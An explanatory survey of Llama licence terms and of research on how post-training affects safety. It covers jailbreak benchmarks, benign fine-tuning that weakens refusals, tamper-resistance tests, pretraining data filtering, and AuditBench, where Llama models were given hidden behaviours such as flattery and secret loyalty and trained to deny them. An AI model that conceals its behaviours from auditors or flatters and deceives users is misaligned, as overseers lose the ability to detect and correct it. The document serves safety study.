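The best-known condition of the Llama 3.1 licence is that a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A company that passes 700 million after the release keeps its rights. In practice, the rule affects a handful of Meta's biggest competitors.

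The naming rule affects more post-training groups. Anyone who trains a model with Llama 3.1 and distributes it must put "Llama" at the beginning of its name and display "Built with Llama". This explains names such as Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 Swallow. Llama 2's licence had no such rule, and the first Swallow models didn't use the prefix. Developers don't always comply. DeepSeek calls its distilled Llama models DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama, with "Llama" near the end.

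Users must also follow Meta's acceptable-use policy, which forbids uses such as developing weapons, writing malware and passing off the model's output as human writing. The policy still applies after further training, because a modified Llama remains under the same licence. Under the policy, Meta does not license the Llama 3.2 and Llama 4 models that accept images to people living in the European Union or companies based there, though they may use products that others have built with these models. A laboratory based in the EU can therefore post-train Llama 3.1 but has no licence to post-train Llama 4 Scout.

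The licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 prohibited using the models' outputs to improve any other language model, but Meta has allowed this since Llama 3.1. A group can therefore use Llama 3.1 405B to write or rate training data for a Qwen model. In the Tülu 3 experiments, the 405B model was almost as good a judge as GPT-4o. The naming rule also applies to models trained on Llama outputs, so if the group released the resulting Qwen model, its name would have to begin with "Llama". OpenAI's terms, by contrast, bar customers from using outputs to develop competing models.

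Training data can add licence conditions. The download page for Tülu 3 8B lists Google's Gemma terms and Alibaba's Qwen licence alongside Meta's, because models from those families helped to produce the data. A developer who builds on Tülu 3 has to consider all three.

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence with no user threshold, naming rule or list of forbidden uses. People who redistribute the model must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they have changed. They may sell their own versions. For someone starting a new project, these terms make the 30-billion-parameter Glimmer legally simpler than any Llama model.

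Muse Spark Open comes under the new Muse Model License instead. Meta calls its commercial terms "limited" and says they allow "many developers" to use the model for free, which implies that others will have to pay or negotiate. A company that plans to sell a tuned version should check whether it qualifies for free use before it rents hardware.

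## What modification does to safety training

A released Llama model refuses harmful requests mostly because of Meta's post-training, which other groups can strengthen, weaken or replace. Among three models built from the same Llama 3.1 70B base, Meta's instruct version scores 76.5 on the Tülu 3 team's safety tests, Tülu 3 70B scores 88.3, and Nous Research's Hermes 3 70B scores 57.9.

### What the safety score measures

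The score is the average of six tests. In each one, a language model called WildGuard identifies which responses are refusals. Four of the tests reward only refusals. HarmBench consists of plainly harmful requests, and the others include many jailbreaks, which are requests worded to get around a model's refusals.

XSTest and WildJailbreak also check for over-refusal, which means refusing harmless requests. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that look unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (a running program). A model loses points if it refuses a safe prompt.

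| Test, 70B models | Llama 3.1 Instruct | Nemotron | Hermes 3 | Tülu 3 after SFT | Tülu 3 final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 80.6 | 84.4 | 54.7 | 98.8 | 97.8 |
| XSTest | 87.1 | 92.0 | 89.3 | 91.1 | 92.4 |
| WildGuardTest | 81.3 | 84.9 | 66.6 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| JailbreakTrigger | 71.0 | 60.5 | 56.3 | 95.3 | 86.7 |
| Do-Anything-Now | 80.0 | 36.3 | 26.7 | 93.7 | 67.7 |
| WildJailbreak | 59.2 | 56.1 | 53.8 | 88.6 | 86.2 |
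| Average | 76.5 | 69.0 | 57.9 | 94.4 | 88.3 |

Over-refusal has little effect on the average. A model that refused everything would score 100 on four tests, 44 on XSTest and between 50 and 90 on WildJailbreak, depending on how much that test's harmless prompts count. Its average would be between 82 and 89, about the same as Tülu 3's. Tülu 3's 92.4 on XSTest is therefore important evidence that it does not simply refuse more of everything.

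Nvidia built Nemotron from Meta's instruct model instead of the base model. Its score on plainly harmful requests rose by about four points, but its score on Do-Anything-Now, a set of jailbreaks, fell from 80.0 to 36.3. Tülu 3 declined in a similar way after SFT, losing one point on HarmBench and 26 on Do-Anything-Now, where it finished below Meta's model. Hermes 3 scored low on every test that rewards only refusals, but much of this is probably intended, because Nous Research aims for models that follow instructions with few refusals of their own.

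The tests also favour Tülu 3 somewhat, because WildGuardTest and WildJailbreak come from the Allen Institute's own safety datasets, and the team used the training portions for SFT. Without these two tests, Tülu 3 70B's lead over Meta's model shrinks from 11.8 points to 6.5. At 405B, Lambert and colleagues report almost the same score for Tülu 3 (86.7) and Meta's version (86.8), and 65.8 for Hermes 3.

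### Losing refusals by accident

The Tülu 3 team started from base models and taught refusals with its own examples. A group that starts from an instruct model can damage Meta's safety training without meaning to.

Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed this with ordinary public datasets in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat with Meta's recommended settings and GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, each for one pass through the data. They gave the fine-tuned models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 5, and the table shows how often it gave the worst rating.

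| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | LLaVA's image examples | 0% | 18.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |

Dolly and Alpaca are both collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why models fine-tuned on them gave more harmful answers. The models may have forgotten their safety training, or training for helpfulness may have made them less likely to refuse. Adding examples of refusals to the Alpaca data reduced GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 31.8% to about 20%, still well above its rate before fine-tuning.

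A much larger study, *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), tested the first explanation by fine-tuning eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

The effect of fine-tuning on safety depended heavily on the type of data. Before fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests. LoRA training on general instructions raised this to between 34% and 59%, and full fine-tuning on the same kinds of data raised it to between 54% and 84%. After LoRA training on GSM8K's word problems or on medical exam questions, the model complied with no more than 1.4%. But training on GSM8K raised compliance in OLMo 2 13B by 23 to 35 percentage points.

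The researchers used probes, simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input, to test whether the models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. They trained the probes to make this distinction on each original model, then applied them unchanged to its fine-tuned versions. They did this at the last token of the user's request and at the last of the marker tokens that follow it, just before the answer begins.

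At the end of the request, the probes separated the two kinds of request as well as before in all 138 models, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last marker, the gap between the two kinds, relative to the spread of the probe's scores, had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the models with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. Fine-tuning had therefore preserved the distinction but changed what happened between reading the request and starting the answer. Probes can detect information in the activations but can't show whether the model uses it, so these results don't fully explain why refusals weaken. They are evidence against simple forgetting, however, and suggest that a repair would not have to reteach the model which requests are harmful.

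Researchers disagree about whether training on mathematics data weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that LoRA training on GSM8K substantially weakened the safety of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, whereas Cao and colleagues found almost no effect. It also proposes a training method that preserves refusals better but may result in lower mathematics accuracy. In a separate test on Qwen 2.5 7B, the method reached 63.5% on GSM8K, compared with 72.5% for ordinary LoRA.

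Differences in settings or chance could explain such conflicts. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that most teams run each experiment once, with one set of training settings, and that different AI judges can rate the same response differently. Cao and colleagues repeated every run with three seeds, and the results for a single model and dataset differed by up to 26 points. A developer who fine-tunes an instruct model can't rely on published averages and needs to test the finished model's refusals as well as its skill at the new task.

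### Training meant to resist tampering

People with a model's weights can also remove its safety training on purpose. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to train models whose safeguards survive later changes, a property called tamper resistance.

Developers of tamper-resistant models often report that their safeguards withstand thousands of steps of further training. In other researchers' tests, the best have lasted several hundred steps, according to a review cited in *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). *TamperBench* tested 21 open-weight models, including five versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct that other teams had trained to resist tampering. It found that tampering could weaken the safeguards of every model while preserving most of its abilities.

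Making a model resistant to tampering can also make it less capable. One of the five protected Llama models scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any tampering, compared with about 45% for the ordinary version. Some of that loss came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues conclude that no existing method gives durable protection.

Meta says that extra safety post-training gave Muse Spark Open "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and that the model met Meta's internal thresholds for release. The announcement includes no results for the model after others have tuned it.

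### Filtering the pretraining data

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place. A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the data before pretraining, so the model never learns it. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each.

Their filter flagged any document containing at least two technical terms from a list that Llama 3.3 70B had extracted from biology papers. The strictest version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main pretraining set. In another version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the data for the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

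The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice biology test used as a proxy for knowledge useful in making weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model scores each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. The team saw no loss in unrelated abilities.

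The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after pretraining withstood. They also kept their protection after training on harmless Wikipedia articles, which quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a model's activations on dangerous topics.

A model trained on filtered data could still answer questions when the prompt included a document with the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defences stopped every attack. The team also tried training models on false information about the topic, which gave no convincing benefit. Only whoever does the pretraining can filter the data, so a group that downloads Llama can't take out what the model has already learned from Meta's data. O'Brien and colleagues note that several large developers,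 including Meta, have mentioned filtering their data, but none has given precise details of what it removed or how well the filter worked.

Stephen Casper, one of the team's leaders, said in an announcement from the University of Oxford (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities". That claim now looks too strong. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, found that the filtered model's measured advantage can vanish or reverse when someone rewrites the same model in an equivalent form. Their training runs were much shorter than the original ones, so the result might differ after 10,000 steps. But they also prove mathematically that a model that lacks information won't necessarily be slow to learn it.

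*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens from training data works better than removing whole documents, which often also contain useful text. The largest filtered models learned the unwanted topic as slowly as if they had 1/7,000 of the compute.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with active suppression. The researchers used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous topic and removed the most medical documents, which made up a fifth of all the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents instead of lowering it. They then counted how many tokens of medical papers each model needed before it could predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

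| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

The ratio grows with model size, which is promising, but the amounts of text are tiny. The largest model was pretrained on about 20 billion tokens, and undoing the suppression took roughly 0.01% as many. Filtering alone failed here after 0.1 million tokens, while in *Deep Ignorance* it held for 300 million. Different tests probably explain most of that gap. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, whereas WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts. Comparing claims of tamper resistance therefore requires checking how each study defined recovery.

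### Llama models with planted flaws

The freedom to modify Llama has also helped safety researchers. Auditors try to find out whether a model has harmful tendencies that its developer didn't intend or disclose, but with an ordinary model nobody knows what an audit should find, so it is hard to tell whether the audit worked. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) solved this by giving Llama 3.3 70B Instruct known flaws and testing whether an auditor could find them.

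The researchers chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, opposition to AI regulation and secret loyalty to a country. For each behaviour, they trained one LoRA adapter on 3,000 conversations in which the assistant showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and another on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional model had shown it. The resulting models often admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to, using either SFT on evasive replies or a preference method that also penalised confessions. This gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

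The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. The team counted an attempt as a success if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts. The most useful additional tool had another model write many varied openings, which the audited model continued as plain text, without the usual chat markers. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. The rate was above 80% for models trained with documents, but the tool helped much less with models trained on conversations.

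Tools that read or alter activations were less helpful, although they are the ones that require access to the weights. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On conversation-trained models, they made almost no difference. One tool, which pushed activations in the direction associated with honesty, reduced overall success to 22.3%. Some tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately, but the agent ignored it or couldn't distinguish it from the noise.

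The models themselves may be the most valuable result for other researchers, because anyone can download them and test a new auditing method against the same known answers. Researchers don't know how well success on planted flaws predicts success on natural ones, since a flaw that arises over long training may leave different traces from one added deliberately with a small adapter.

Open models also let outsiders study how developers give an assistant its personality and values, which companies rarely describe in detail. *Open Character Training* (2025), by Sharan Maiya, Henning Bartsch, Nathan Lambert and Evan Hubinger, used Llama 3.1 8B, a Qwen model and a Gemma model. The researchers wrote short lists of principles for 11 characters, including humorous, caring and malevolent ones. Given these principles, a stronger model answered prompts, and the researchers used DPO to train the smaller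 model to prefer those answers to its own. The smaller model then wrote about its character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers used both kinds of text as examples for SFT.

When users told the model to drop the role, it kept the new character more reliably than one set by a written instruction. Scores on common benchmarks hardly changed. The malevolent character shows that the method works equally well for good and bad principles.

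### The argument over open release

Supporters of open release argue that it spreads both the benefits of AI and the ability to examine it. In announcing Muse Spark Open, Meta said people should be free to run advanced models wherever they like, including at home, and described open release as part of how safety research advances. O'Brien and colleagues, who work on the risks, also list transparency, research and a wider distribution of power as advantages. AuditBench is a good example of the research benefit. Anthropic keeps its own weights private, but its staff helped build this public test on Llama.

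Opponents of open release point out that a company hosting its own model can watch for misuse, filter requests and close accounts, while the developer of a downloaded model can't. Many governments worry about models that nobody can recall, according to the University of Oxford's announcement. The results on tamper resistance strengthen this argument because they mean a developer has to judge a release by what the model could do without its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues estimate that open models reach the ability of closed ones six to twelve months later, so when a danger appears in a closed model, there is little time to prepare for it in open ones.

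The risk an open model adds depends largely on what people can already do without it. A model that repeats dangerous information adds little if the information is easy to find with a search engine, but one that could guide a novice through a difficult project would add more. The comparison with closed models also depends on whether their owners sell fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo, like Llama 2, refused less after fine-tuning, which they did through OpenAI's own service. They argued that such services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones. But the owner of a closed model can still inspect customers' data, test the tuned model and shut it down.

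### When a modifier takes on a provider's duties

When someone modifies a released model, there is also the question of who is responsible for the result. Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model also becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used for the original. Their duties then cover only the modification.

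Tülu 3 is far below this limit. Measured in H100-hours, its final runs used 0.12% of Meta's total for the 405B model, 0.10% for the 70B and 0.06% for the 8B. The rule counts arithmetic operations instead of hours, but Tülu 3 would stay under the limit by that measure too, even with all the failed runs included. Even the first Swallow models, which added 100 billion tokens of pretraining to Llama 2's two trillion, increased the total by only about 5%.

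The limit therefore exempts almost everyone who post-trains Llama, including people whose training removes most of a model's refusals. Cao and colleagues saw this happen with only 1,600 harmless examples per run. A product built on such a model may still fall under other parts of the Act. In 2023, Qi and colleagues doubted that existing law would hold anyone liable if a modifier accidentally removed a safeguard and harm followed. They argued that a company tuning a model for a school tutoring app should invest in its own safety work rather than rely on the original developer's.
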